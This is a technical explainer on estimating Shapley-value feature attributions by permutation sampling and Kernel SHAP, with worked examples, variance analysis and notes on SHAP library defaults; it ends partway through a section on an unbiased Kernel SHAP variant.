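# Estimating Shapley values by permutation sampling, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP: how stable the scores are

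## What a Shapley value is and why estimates of it vary

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn more together than apart. Machine-learning practitioners now use it to divide a model's single prediction among its input features, giving each feature one number. For a model that scores loan applications, these numbers show how much the applicant's income raised the score and how much a missed payment lowered it. An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a random sample of subsets, so two runs on the same model and applicant can return different numbers and sometimes rank the features differently.

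### Coalitions and the value function

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce Shapley values with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. How much an employee adds to profit depends on who else is there. For example, a salesperson adds little on a day when nobody is making the product.

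In a prediction, the features take the place of the employees. A coalition S is a set of features treated as present, and the rest are masked. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i is added.

A company can open with half its staff, but a model with ten inputs always needs ten numbers, so somebody has to choose values for the masked features. Chen and colleagues distinguish three main approaches. The simplest replaces each masked feature with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the column average, though the choice of baseline is often arbitrary. The marginal approach takes values from other rows of real data, called the background data, and averages the model's output over those rows. The conditional approach also averages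 the output, but only over values that are plausible given the features still present. The conditional approach is much harder to estimate, and it can assign credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature correlates with one it does use.

General-purpose SHAP software (the name stands for Shapley additive explanations) normally takes the marginal approach. With K background rows z₁ to z_K, a model f and an input x, the value function is

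v(S) = (1/K) × Σₖ f(x on the features in S, zₖ on all the others)

A coalition evaluation is one computation of v(S) and takes K model calls. The SHAP library uses at most 100 background rows by default and subsamples larger tables, because running time grows with the number of rows.

The masking rule determines what the scores mean, as well as affecting speed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the input being explained. Against a reference point of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so each gets a score of ½. Against a reference point of (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct. They differ because they compare the same prediction with different reference points.

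### The formula and its axioms

A feature's marginal contribution changes with the company it keeps, so a single score has to be some kind of average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the averaging rule as a story about arrivals. The players enter in a random order, with all orderings equally likely, and each player's value is the expected amount by which they raise the total on arrival. For d features there are d! orderings, and the score of feature i is

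φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ over all orderings of ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) )

where P is the set of features ahead of i in the ordering. Many orderings put the same set ahead of i, and the calculation can treat them together. If S is that set, its members can arrive in |S|! orders and the features behind i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. Grouping the terms this way turns the average over orderings into a weighted sum over subsets:

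φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The two formulas always give the same number, but they suggest different shortcuts. The first invites sampling orderings, the second sampling coalitions.

Other averages are possible. What singles this one out is that no other rule satisfies four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is the gap between this prediction and the average output over the background rows.
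- Symmetry: two features that make equal marginal contributions to every coalition get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v, whatever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

Some texts list three axioms rather than four, but the two lists are equivalent. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, Shapley's original efficiency axiom applies to any group that includes every player who affects the result, and requires the scores within the group to add up to what the group earns. If a player who contributes nothing joins such a group, its earnings stay the same, so that player's score must be zero.

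### A four-feature example

Suppose a model has features A, B, C and D, and its value function v is the sum of three effects. With no features present, v is 0. It rises by 3 if A is present, by 6 if A, B and C are all present, and by 2 if C and D are both present, so with all four features it is 11. The interaction order of an effect is the number of features that must be present for it to appear, so these effects have orders 1, 3 and 2.

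The axioms are enough to find the exact scores without either formula. D has no part in the 6-point effect, so it gets zero for that effect as a null player. A, B and C are interchangeable in it, so they get equal scores by symmetry. Those scores must add up to 6 by efficiency, so each player gets 2. The same reasoning gives A all of the first effect and splits the last one equally between C and D. By additivity, we can then sum the columns to get the total scores.

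| Effect | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 if A is present | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 if A, B and C are present | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 if C and D are present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Sarpong and Commey give the general version of this argument. Every value function that is zero for the empty coalition is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing effects like these, and the axioms require each effect to be split equally, so the Shapley value is unique.

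Averaging C's contribution over the 24 orderings gives the same value. C adds 6 if A and B arrive before it and 2 if D does, so it adds 8 if all three do. It adds 8 in six orderings, 6 in two, 2 in six and nothing in the other ten. The total is 72, and 72/24 = 3.

### Why the exact answer costs 2^d evaluations

The equal-split shortcut requires the list of effects, which someone explaining a black-box model does not have. They can only choose coalitions and record the outputs. If they evaluated all eleven coalitions of at most two features in the example, they would find the effect of A and the joint effect of C and D, but they would miss the 6-point effect, which is more than half of the total.

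Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features requires evaluating all 2^d coalitions: 16 for four features, 1,024 for ten, and 1,048,576 for twenty. None can be skipped, because v(S) enters every feature's score in the subset formula with a nonzero weight, positive for the features in S and negative for those outside it, so a different value at any one coalition would change all the scores. The count of 2^d assumes that the software stores each v(S) and reuses it. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) calculate in *llmSHAP* that evaluating each feature's sum afresh multiplies the number of evaluations by the number of features, which would mean 64 evaluations instead of 16 in the four-feature example.

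With 100 background rows, one exact explanation of a twenty-feature prediction takes about 105 million model calls. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features. The structure of some models, notably ensembles of decision trees, allows an exact calculation in polynomial time. For an arbitrary model, people usually fix a budget, meaning a number of coalition evaluations, and estimate the Shapley values. Permutation sampling averages over randomly drawn orderings of the features, Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression to sampled coalitions, and Partition SHAP reduces the computation by dividing credit down a tree of feature groups.

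### Bias, variance and stability

An estimate can miss in two ways, and the distinction matters for everything that follows. Call the exact quantity that a method approaches as its budget grows its target. Bias is the difference between the target and the average estimate over many runs. Variance measures how far individual runs scatter around their own average. For the squared error of an estimate, Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, use the standard decomposition

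average squared error = variance + bias²

They also distinguish unbiased estimators from consistent ones, which are easy to confuse. An unbiased estimator is right on average at any budget, while a consistent one converges on the right answer as the budget grows but may be off on average before then.

The four-feature example shows variance without bias. One analyst draws the single ordering A, B, C, D and records what each feature adds on arrival, which is 3 for A, 0 for B, 6 for C and 2 for D. Another draws D, C, B, A and gets 9 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. Both sets of scores add up to 11. The procedure is unbiased, since the average over all 24 orderings is exact, but the first analyst would report C as the most important feature and the second would report A.

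This scatter is usually measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated runs with the same budget. When an estimate averages n independent draws, its variance is proportional to 1/n and its standard error to 1/√n. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times the budget, and gaining one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times the budget.

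Stability is agreement between repeated runs on the same model and input, and it does not show that the scores are accurate. The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes each feature in turn from the full set and records the drop in output. It needs five coalition evaluations in the example and involves no random draw, so it returns the same scores every time: A 9, B 6, C 8 and D 2. These are badly wrong as estimates of the Shapley values. They add up to 25 instead of 11, because the method counts the 6-point effect three times and the 2-point effect twice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in which compressing the background data by clustering made reruns agree with each other but often not with the scores from the full background.

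Repeated runs can therefore reveal variance but not bias. Detecting bias requires comparing the estimates with the target, or with an estimate of it that uses much more computation.

### Why small changes matter to users

People mostly read these explanations as ranked lists of the features that mattered most, and a ranking can change even when the scores barely do. If a run on the example returned B 2.6 and C 2.4, with A and D exact, no score would be off by more than 0.6 and the total would still be 11, but B and C would swap ranks. Hwang and colleagues give a more drastic case from a German credit dataset, in which the model rejects an applicant they call Alice with high confidence. In one run, her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration rank highest. In a second run, with the same trained model and the same input, the top three are all different: savings, checking account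 status and credit history. Alice would draw quite different conclusions from the two runs about what to change before applying again.

### What differs between two runs

Even with the model and input fixed, three things can vary. The most familiar is the choice of coalitions. A budget below 2^d leaves some coalitions out, and changing the random seed changes which ones. A larger budget reduces this variation, and enumerating every coalition removes it.

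A new sample of background rows changes v(S) itself, so the scores can move even if the software evaluates every coalition. Chen and colleagues point out that independently drawn rows give an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole data distribution. On that view, the movement is ordinary sampling noise. Hwang and colleagues stress that each set of rows defines its own value function, so runs with different rows estimate slightly different quantities. Both descriptions are fair, and on either one, evaluating more coalitions does not reduce this variation.

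Rerunning the SHAP library may not reveal this variation. When the library samples 100 rows from a large background table, it uses a fixed random seed by default, so reruns on the same table use the same rows. The rows can still change between library versions, because version 0.42 switched from sampling with replacement to sampling without it.

Randomness in the model's own output is a newer problem. The Shapley axioms assume that v(S) is a single number, but a large language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues show that efficiency is the axiom at risk. In the four-feature example, the value of the coalition {A, B} is added in the scores of A and B and subtracted in those of C and D, so it cancels when the four scores are summed. If the software queries the model again for each score,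 the four values can differ and fail to cancel, and the scores may not add up to the total. Storing the first answer for each coalition restores the sum but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but does not guarantee the sum if new answers are drawn for each score.

Retraining differs from other sources of variation because it replaces the model. Two models of similar accuracy can rely on different features, so a change in the scores may correctly reflect a change in the model's behavior. Hwang and colleagues separate this effect from variation in the estimate by using one seed for training and another for the explanation, though the second seed controls only the background rows reliably, not the choice of coalitions. Without such a separation, an analyst who reruns the whole pipeline, including training, and finds a new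 feature at the top cannot tell whether the model changed or only the estimate did. The analyst can find out by saving the trained model and rerunning only the explanation.

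## Permutation sampling: averaging over random orderings

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging each feature's marginal contribution over a limited number of random orderings instead of all d! orderings.

Permutation sampling is nearly as old as the Shapley value. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace it to Mann and Shapley, who used random sampling in 1960 to solve voting games based on the electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada analysed it more generally in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Štrumbelj and Kononenko then applied it to individual predictions of machine-learning models in papers from 2010 and 2014. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, credit the 2009, 2010 and 2014 papers with the permutation form of SHAP.

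### The algorithm

Explaining one prediction with n orderings takes four steps:

1. Shuffle the d features into a random order, with all d! orders equally likely.
2. Evaluate v with no features present.
3. Add the features one at a time in the shuffled order. Evaluate v after each addition and record the change as the contribution of the feature just added.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles until there are n sets of contributions, then average them feature by feature.

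In the four-feature example, v takes the values 0, 3, 3, 9 and 11 under the ordering A, B, C, D. The changes for A to D are (3, 0, 6, 2), while the exact scores are (5, 2, 3, 1).

One walk takes d + 1 coalition evaluations and gives a contribution for every feature. Evaluating v separately with and without each feature would take 2d evaluations, so reusing the previous value at each step saves roughly half the work, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Every walk starts from the empty coalition and ends at the full one, so software that stores those two values needs only d − 1 new evaluations for each further walk.

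### Unbiasedness, the total and the standard error

A single random ordering gives an unbiased estimate of a feature's Shapley value, so the average over n random orderings is unbiased for any n.

Each run's scores also add up to the right total. Along one ordering the contributions are

(v(first feature) − v(none)) + (v(first two) − v(first feature)) + … + (v(all) − v(all but the last))

and everything cancels except v(all) − v(none). If the total is right for every ordering, it is right for their average. An analyst who checks that the scores sum correctly will therefore get a pass after one ordering as easily as after ten thousand, and learns nothing about whether the budget was large enough.

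If a feature's contribution in one random ordering has variance σ², the average over n independent orderings has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n. In the example, feature A's contribution includes the 6-point effect only when A comes after both B and C, which happens in a third of orderings. Its contribution is 9 in those orderings and 3 in the rest, so the mean is 5 and the variance is 4²/3 + 2² × 2/3 = 8.

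A's own 3-point effect adds nothing to the variance, because A is credited with it at any position in the ordering. All the variance comes from interactions. C has the largest variance, 11, because it takes part in two interactions and tends to be credited with both when it comes late in the ordering. Without interactions, the variance is zero and a single ordering gives the exact scores. Mitchell and colleagues left purely linear models out of their experiments for that reason.

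### Pairing each ordering with its reverse

Most current software draws a random ordering, walks through it forwards and then backwards, and repeats. This is paired sampling, which statisticians call antithetic sampling. The two orderings in a pair are not independent, but the reverse of a uniformly random ordering is also uniformly random, so the estimate stays unbiased.

Reversing A, B, C, D gives contributions of (9, 0, 2, 0), in the order A to D. Averaged with (3, 0, 6, 2), that makes (6, 0, 4, 1). The two walks share the empty and the full coalition, so the pair takes 2d coalition evaluations, or eight in the example. Two independent orderings cost the same, which makes the comparison of variances a fair one:

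| Variance of the estimate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 8 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Two independent orderings | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| One ordering and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Pairing helps here because a feature that arrives early in one walk arrives late in the other, so a low contribution tends to come with a high one. If the two contributions have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The correlation is −½ for A, which halves the variance compared with independent draws, and −1 for D, which removes it entirely.

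What remains comes from the 6-point effect. In any ordering, the last of A, B and C to arrive collects all 6 points. In the reverse, whichever of them came first collects the 6. The one in the middle never gets anything. A pair therefore splits the effect 3, 3 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 2, and only three results are possible, each in a third of runs:

| Feature in the middle | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
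| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact scores | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

When A is in the middle, the run wrongly ranks C above A. None of the three results has the full ranking right. The second ranks D above B, and the third ranks B above C.

The benefit of pairing shrinks as the interaction order rises. Each pair of orderings splits an effect that needs k features equally between only two of them. For that effect alone, a pair has (k − 2)/(k − 1) times the variance of two independent orderings. This ratio is 0 for k = 2, 1/2 for k = 3 and 8/9 for k = 10.

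Pairing an ordering with its reverse can also increase the variance. Suppose a model has three interchangeable features and outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 when zero, one, two and three of them are present. The first and last features added contribute 1 each, and the middle one contributes 0. Each feature makes the same contribution in the reversed ordering, so the second ordering adds no information, and the average over the pair has twice the variance of an average over two independent orderings.

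That model is contrived, and the experimental evidence favors pairing. Mitchell and colleagues compared pairing with independent orderings and three other sampling schemes on six tabular datasets with between 8 and 107 features. They trained boosted decision trees on each dataset and calculated exact Shapley values with an algorithm specific to trees, using 100 background rows. They estimated the scores 25 times for each of ten predictions per dataset. Paired orderings had the lowest error of the existing methods on all six datasets.

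### Why one pair is exact for two-feature interactions

D's variance of zero is an example of a general result. One ordering and its reverse give exact scores for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. The SHAP manual had long stated this, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it after finding no proof in the literature.

Suppose v is a sum of individual effects and two-feature effects. Write bᵢ for the effect of feature i alone and wᵢⱼ for the extra amount that appears when i and j are both present. Splitting each two-feature effect equally gives the exact score:

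φᵢ = bᵢ + ½ × Σ over all other features j of wᵢⱼ

In a given ordering, feature i contributes bᵢ plus wᵢⱼ for every feature j that comes before it. In the reverse ordering, i contributes bᵢ plus wᵢⱼ for every j that came after it in the original. The average of the two contributions is therefore bᵢ plus half the sum of wᵢⱼ over all other features, which is φᵢ. This holds for any ordering and its reverse.

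In the example, D is only in the 2-point effect with C, and its score is exact after one pair even though C is also in a three-feature effect. Whether a feature's score is exact after one pair depends on how many features are in the effects that include it.

An ensemble of decision trees of depth two always meets the condition, because each path from root to leaf tests at most two features. No interaction can then exceed order two, so one pair is enough. The trees in the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues had a maximum depth of six, which allows interactions up to order six.

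The stability of the scores also depends on the output scale. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds, so any single ordering gives the exact Shapley values on that scale. Converting the output to a probability applies a nonlinear function to the sum, which generally creates interactions of every order, so the scores can vary between runs.

The theorem also gives a simple test for interactions of order three or higher. The value function must have one if two pairs disagree about any feature by more than rounding error. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because two pairs can agree by chance, as they do a third of the time in the example.

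### The central limit theorem and its covariance

For most models one pair is not exact, and the analyst needs to know how far off the average of several might be. Each pair gives a vector of d scores, and separate pairs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the classical central limit theorem applies. Mayer and Wüthrich write it for n pairs as

√n × (estimated scores − exact scores) → Normal(0, Σ)

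where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores from a single pair. With enough pairs, the errors follow a bell curve around zero with covariance Σ/n.

Nobody knows Σ in advance, but the run itself supplies an estimate. The analyst keeps the score vector x₁, …, xₙ from each pair instead of only the running average x̄, and calculates

Σ̂ = (1/(n − 1)) × Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)(xₖ − x̄)ᵀ

The standard error of feature i's score is then √(Σ̂ᵢᵢ/n), and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95 percent interval. Computing these requires no extra model calls, but the calculation has to treat each pair as one draw. Counting the two walks as independent orderings would overstate A's standard error in the example by a factor of √2, and would give D a nonzero standard error even though its score is exact.

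The off-diagonal entries of Σ matter for rankings. In the example, the exact matrix for one pair is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative entries arise because A, B and C share a fixed amount, so a run that gives one of them too much gives the others too little. For one pair, the variance of the difference between A and C is 2 + 2 − 2 × (−1) = 6. Assuming independence would give 4 and would overstate confidence in which one ranks higher. The exact scores of A and C are 2 apart, so it takes six pairs for the gap to equal two standard errors of the difference. C and B are only 1 apart, so it takes 24 pairs.

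Mayer and Wüthrich checked the theorem by simulation on value functions with four and ten features and interactions of every order. The standard errors from the formula closely matched the scatter they observed, and the bias was negligible. But their smallest sample was 256 pairs, far more than most software draws by default, so the check is weak evidence about small samples. With few pairs, the estimate of Σ can be badly wrong. In the four-feature example, there is a one in nine chance that three pairs all have the same feature in the middle. The analyst would then calculate a standard error of zero for every feature, even though one score was off by 2.

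### The Hoeffding bound

Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded independent draws, gives a guarantee that holds at any sample size and does not require an estimate of the variance. If a feature's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of width R, the probability that the average over n orderings misses the exact score by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²/R²). Setting that probability to δ and solving for n gives

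n ≥ R² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 orderings for one feature. Dividing δ by twenty gives the same overall confidence for twenty features at once and raises the number to about 33,400.

These figures are far higher than most explanations need. With ten features, an exact calculation takes 1,024 coalition evaluations, while 18,400 orderings would take about 166,000 if the software stored only the values of the empty and full coalitions. With twenty features, the same number of orderings would take about 350,000 evaluations, a third of what an exact calculation takes.

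The bound is loose because it uses only the range, so it has to cover the worst case, in which half the contributions lie at each end. Most features are less extreme. If the contributions have a range of 1 but a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of orderings needed by the central limit theorem is 1.96² × 0.1²/0.01², or about 385, which is 48 times fewer than the bound requires. The gap is much smaller for A in the example, whose contributions lie at the two ends of their range. An error of 0.5 at 95 percent confidence needs 266 independent orderings by the Hoeffding bound and 123 by the normal approximation.

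The range R is also hard to know for a black-box model. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, we know in advance only that each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so R is 2, which quadruples the number of orderings to about 73,800. The bound is useful when someone needs a guarantee before running anything, but a standard error estimated from the run is a much better guide to the precision of a particular explanation.

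### Choosing orderings instead of drawing them

Reversing an ordering is a simple way to make the second walk unlike the first. Mitchell and colleagues tried four designs for spreading a whole set of orderings more evenly, to see whether this would work better still. For ordinary integrals, well-spaced points, known as quasi-Monte Carlo points, often give more accurate estimates than random ones, but nobody had worked out how to space orderings for this purpose.

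Kernel herding picks orderings one at a time. It measures how similar two orderings are by counting the pairs of features they put in opposite order. At each step, the program drew 25 random candidates and kept the one least similar to the orderings already chosen. Under certain conditions, the error with n orderings shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Using four times as many orderings would then cut the error to a quarter instead of a half. Sequential Bayesian quadrature also picks orderings one at a time, but weights them unequally to minimize the remaining uncertainty. The weights may not add up to one, in which case the scores no longer sum to the right total.

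The other two designs place orderings on a sphere, with similar orderings close together and each ordering opposite its reverse. The problem then becomes how to space points on the sphere. The orthogonal design picks d − 1 random directions at right angles to each other, plus their opposites, and converts them into 2(d − 1) orderings. The Sobol design maps a standard sequence of evenly spread points onto the sphere.

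Mitchell and colleagues tested all four methods against paired sampling on the same six datasets and tree models. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on two small problems with eight and ten features, but did worse than paired sampling on the two largest, which had 90 and 107 features. The Sobol design did worse than paired sampling on four of the six. Only the orthogonal design did better than paired sampling on all six, though the two were about the same at small sample sizes. The pattern was similar for small neural networks.

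That last result fits the orthogonal design, which extends pairing from two related orderings to a set of 2(d − 1). The design gives its full advantage only when the budget covers a complete set. With 107 features, a set has 212 orderings and requires more than 22,000 coalition evaluations.

The designs can also be compared without a model, by measuring how evenly each one spreads its orderings. On this measure too, the gains fade as features are added. For 1,000 orderings of ten features, herding scored 0.013 and pairs 0.027 (lower is better). With 200 features, the scores were 0.026 and 0.027, and herding took four minutes just to choose the orderings.

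In July 2025 ModelOriented (2025), the group behind the R package kernelshap, added a permutation sampler that uses a more modest version of the idea. It balances the orderings so that each feature comes first once in every run of d pairs. In the four-feature example, balancing four pairs this way lowers the variance of A's score from 0.5 to about 0.41. Balancing requires no extra evaluations and leaves the estimate unbiased.

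### Default budgets in current software

According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer*, permutation sampling is the SHAP library's default model-agnostic method for tabular data, and the library uses an exact calculation only when there are few enough features. The max_evals setting limits the number of model evaluations. Tessl's *Model Explainers*, a third-party guide to the library, gives its default as 500 for each prediction.

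The explainer always completes whole passes, each consisting of an ordering and its reverse. ModelOriented count 2d + 1 evaluations per pass, one more than the number of distinct coalitions, because the second walk ends where the first began. The number of pairs is therefore max_evals divided by 2d + 1, rounded down:

| Features | Pairs with max_evals = 500 | max_evals needed for ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
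| 10 | 23 | 210 |
| 20 | 12 | 410 |
| 50 | 4 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 2 | 2,010 |

A fixed evaluation budget covers fewer pairs as the number of features grows. With 250 or more features, 500 evaluations do not cover even one pair. With 100 features, the default budget covers only two pairs, and the resulting scores can change a good deal from run to run if the model has interactions of order three or higher.

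The library's older shap_values method sets the number of passes directly and defaults to ten. Each pass takes 2(d + 1) evaluations according to SHAP, counting both walks in full. For 100 features, ten passes instead of two would make the standard error about 2.2 times smaller, so two people using the same explainer on the same model can get quite different precision depending on which method they call. Version 0.52.0, released on May 28, 2026 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), corrected how shap_values calculates max_evals (*What's Changed*). The same call may therefore average over a different number of orderings before and after that update.

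The R package's permutation function, *permshap*, calculates exact scores by default for up to eight features. With more features, it adds orderings until the scores reach a set precision, and it reports standard errors. ModelOriented note that the Python library provides no standard errors. The SHAP documentation lists an option, error_bounds, that is off by default, but does not define what it returns. A Python user can get standard errors without this option by setting max_evals to 2d + 1, enough for one pair of orderings, and running the explainer repeatedly with different seeds. The average of those runs is the estimate, and the covariance formula above gives its standard errors.

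## Kernel SHAP: fitting a weighted regression to sampled coalitions

Kernel SHAP fits an additive model, with one coefficient per feature, to the outputs of a sample of coalitions and reports the coefficients as estimated Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017, in the paper that gave SHAP its name. The method relies on the fact that if the regression includes every coalition and weights them in the right way, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) traces this result back to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

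### The regression and its weights

The additive model predicts v(S) by adding up one number for each feature in S:

v(S) ≈ v(none) + Σ over i in S of βᵢ

No four numbers can reproduce v in the four-feature example, because the 6-point effect appears only when A, B and C are all present. The regression finds the numbers that come closest, by minimizing

Σ over all S except the empty and the full coalition of μ(S) × ( v(S) − v(none) − Σ over i in S of βᵢ )²

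subject to the constraint that the coefficients add up to v(all) − v(none). The constraint is the efficiency axiom, so Kernel SHAP scores have the right total at any budget, as permutation scores do. The weights are the "kernel" in the method's name:

μ(S) = (d − 1) / ( N(|S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) )

where N(s) is the number of coalitions of size s. For the empty and the full coalition the formula would give an infinite weight, which amounts to requiring the model to fit those two exactly.

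With four features the weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 4/11 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/11 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 4/11 |

As the number of features grows, very small and very large coalitions get more weight relative to mid-sized ones. With twenty features, coalitions of sizes 1 and 19 together get about 30 percent of the total weight, and those of size 10 get less than 3 percent.

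Musco and Witter give a short proof that these weights produce Shapley values. Because the weights depend only on coalition size, the regression treats all features alike and has a simple solution. Every feature starts with an equal share of the total, (v(all) − v(none))/d. Then each coalition S adds (d − |S|) × w × v(S) to the score of every feature inside it and subtracts |S| × w × v(S) from the score of every feature outside it, where w = μ(S)/(d − 1). The factors (d − |S|) × w and |S| × w equal the weights that v(S) has in the subset formula for the Shapley value, for features inside and outside S respectively, so the regression solution matches that formula term by term.

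This form also shows how a single evaluation contributes to every score. In the example, v is 9 for the coalition {A, B, C} and w is 1/12, so the evaluation adds 0.75 to the scores of A, B and C each and subtracts 2.25 from D's. In permutation sampling, the same evaluation would affect only the scores of the feature that completed the coalition and the feature added next.

### Solving it from a sample

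The basic version of Kernel SHAP draws n coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to μ(S), and evaluates v for each. It then fits the regression with every draw counting equally, because the sampling has already applied the weights. Covert and Lee write out the solution. Let z be a coalition written as a column of ones (present) and zeros (masked), and let **1** be a column of ones. From the sample, calculate

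Â = (1/n) × Σ z zᵀ and b̂ = (1/n) × Σ z × (v(z) − v(none))

The matrix Â records how often each pair of features appeared together, and b̂ averages the outputs of the coalitions that contained each feature. The estimated scores are

β̂ = Â⁻¹ ( b̂ − **1** × (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂ − v(all) + v(none)) / (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹**1**) )

The term Â⁻¹b̂ is ordinary least squares, and the rest is the correction that makes the scores add up to the right total.

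The arithmetic is easier to follow for a coalition and its complement, meaning the coalition of all the other features. In the example, v is 3 for {A}, which suggests a score of 3 for A. But v is 2 for {B, C, D} and 11 for all four features, which suggests a score of 9. The regression gives the two equal weight, so together they point to a score of 6. In general, each such pair contributes one equation:

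sum of the scores in S = ½ × ( v(S) − v(none) + v(all) − v(complement of S) )

The 14 coalitions between the empty and the full one form seven pairs:

| Pair | Equation from the pair | Exact value of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| {A} and {B, C, D} | A = 6 | 5 |
| {B} and {A, C, D} | B = 3 | 2 |
| {C} and {A, B, D} | C = 4 | 3 |
| {D} and {A, B, C} | D = 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | A + B = 6 | 7 |
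| {A, C} and {B, D} | A + C = 7 | 8 |
| {A, D} and {B, C} | A + D = 7 | 6 |

Since the total is fixed at 11, three pairs can be enough to determine all four scores, using eight evaluations. A run that draws the first three pairs returns 6, 3, 4 and −2 for A to D. One that draws the second, third and fourth returns 3, 3, 4 and 1. The most important feature is A in the first run and C in the second, and the first run gives D a negative score although adding D never lowers the output.

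Three pairs are not always enough. The pairs headed by {A}, {B} and {A, B} do not determine how the remaining value is split between C and D. Mayer and Wüthrich note that a random sample can fail to determine the scores at any sample size. In the example, this happens with 53 percent of samples of three pairs drawn with replacement, and with about 0.2 percent of samples of ten. Covert and Lee had left open whether Kernel SHAP is unbiased. Strictly speaking, it cannot be, because its estimate sometimes does not exist.

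### What the SHAP library does

The SHAP library avoids most of this trouble by evaluating some groups of coalitions in full before it samples any at random. It starts with every coalition of sizes 1 and d − 1, then moves to every coalition of sizes 2 and d − 2, and so on. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) calls each such group a layer. The library completes a layer only if the remaining budget covers it and random sampling would draw each of its coalitions at least once on average. When a layer fails either condition, the library uses the rest of the budget on random coalitions from all the remaining layers.

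Kelodjou and colleagues give an example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 evaluations. The library evaluates all 30 coalitions in the first layer and all 210 in the second. That leaves 960 evaluations, enough to cover the 910 coalitions in the third layer. But random sampling would put only about 250 draws in that layer, so the library samples all 960 from coalitions of 3 to 12 features. According to Musco and Witter, the library also adds the complement of each coalition it draws.

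Kelodjou and colleagues give the recommended budget as 2d + 2¹¹ coalitions, where d is the number of features. With up to eleven features, this covers every coalition, so the regression is exact. With twenty features, the budget is 2,088. By the rule above, the library would evaluate the 420 coalitions in the first two layers and sample the other 1,668 from the more than one million that remain. Defaults can change between versions, so it is safer to set the budget explicitly with the nsamples argument and report it with the scores.

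In the four-feature example, enumerating only the first layer means evaluating the first four pairs in the table plus the empty and full coalitions, which takes ten evaluations. The four equations alone give scores of 6, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. The total has to be 11, so the regression lowers each score by 0.75 and returns 5.25, 2.25, 3.25 and 0.25. This result involves no chance and ranks the features correctly, but D gets only a quarter of its exact score. The first layer overstates the 6-point effect, and the correction is spread over all four features, including D, which has no part in that effect. Adding the last three pairs covers all 16 coalitions and gives the exact scores of 5, 2, 3 and 1.

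The library can also restrict the explanation to a few features by using an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each coefficient and so pushes the weakest ones to zero. It then refits the regression with only the remaining features. In the example, keeping just A and C gives 6.5 for A and 4.5 for C, even with all 16 coalitions, because A and C absorb the credit of the dropped features. More evaluations do not remove this error, since selection changes the quantity being estimated. Selection can also make scores look less stable across reruns, because a feature near the cutoff may get an ordinary score in one run and zero in the next. Anyone who needs a score for every feature should switch selection off explicitly with the l1_reg argument.

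### Bias, variance and the unbiased version

Covert and Lee modified Kernel SHAP so that they could analyze it. The matrix Â estimates an average that depends only on d, not on the model, so they calculated that average exactly and estimated only b̂ from the sample. The resulting estimator is unbiased, and its variance is easy to write down.

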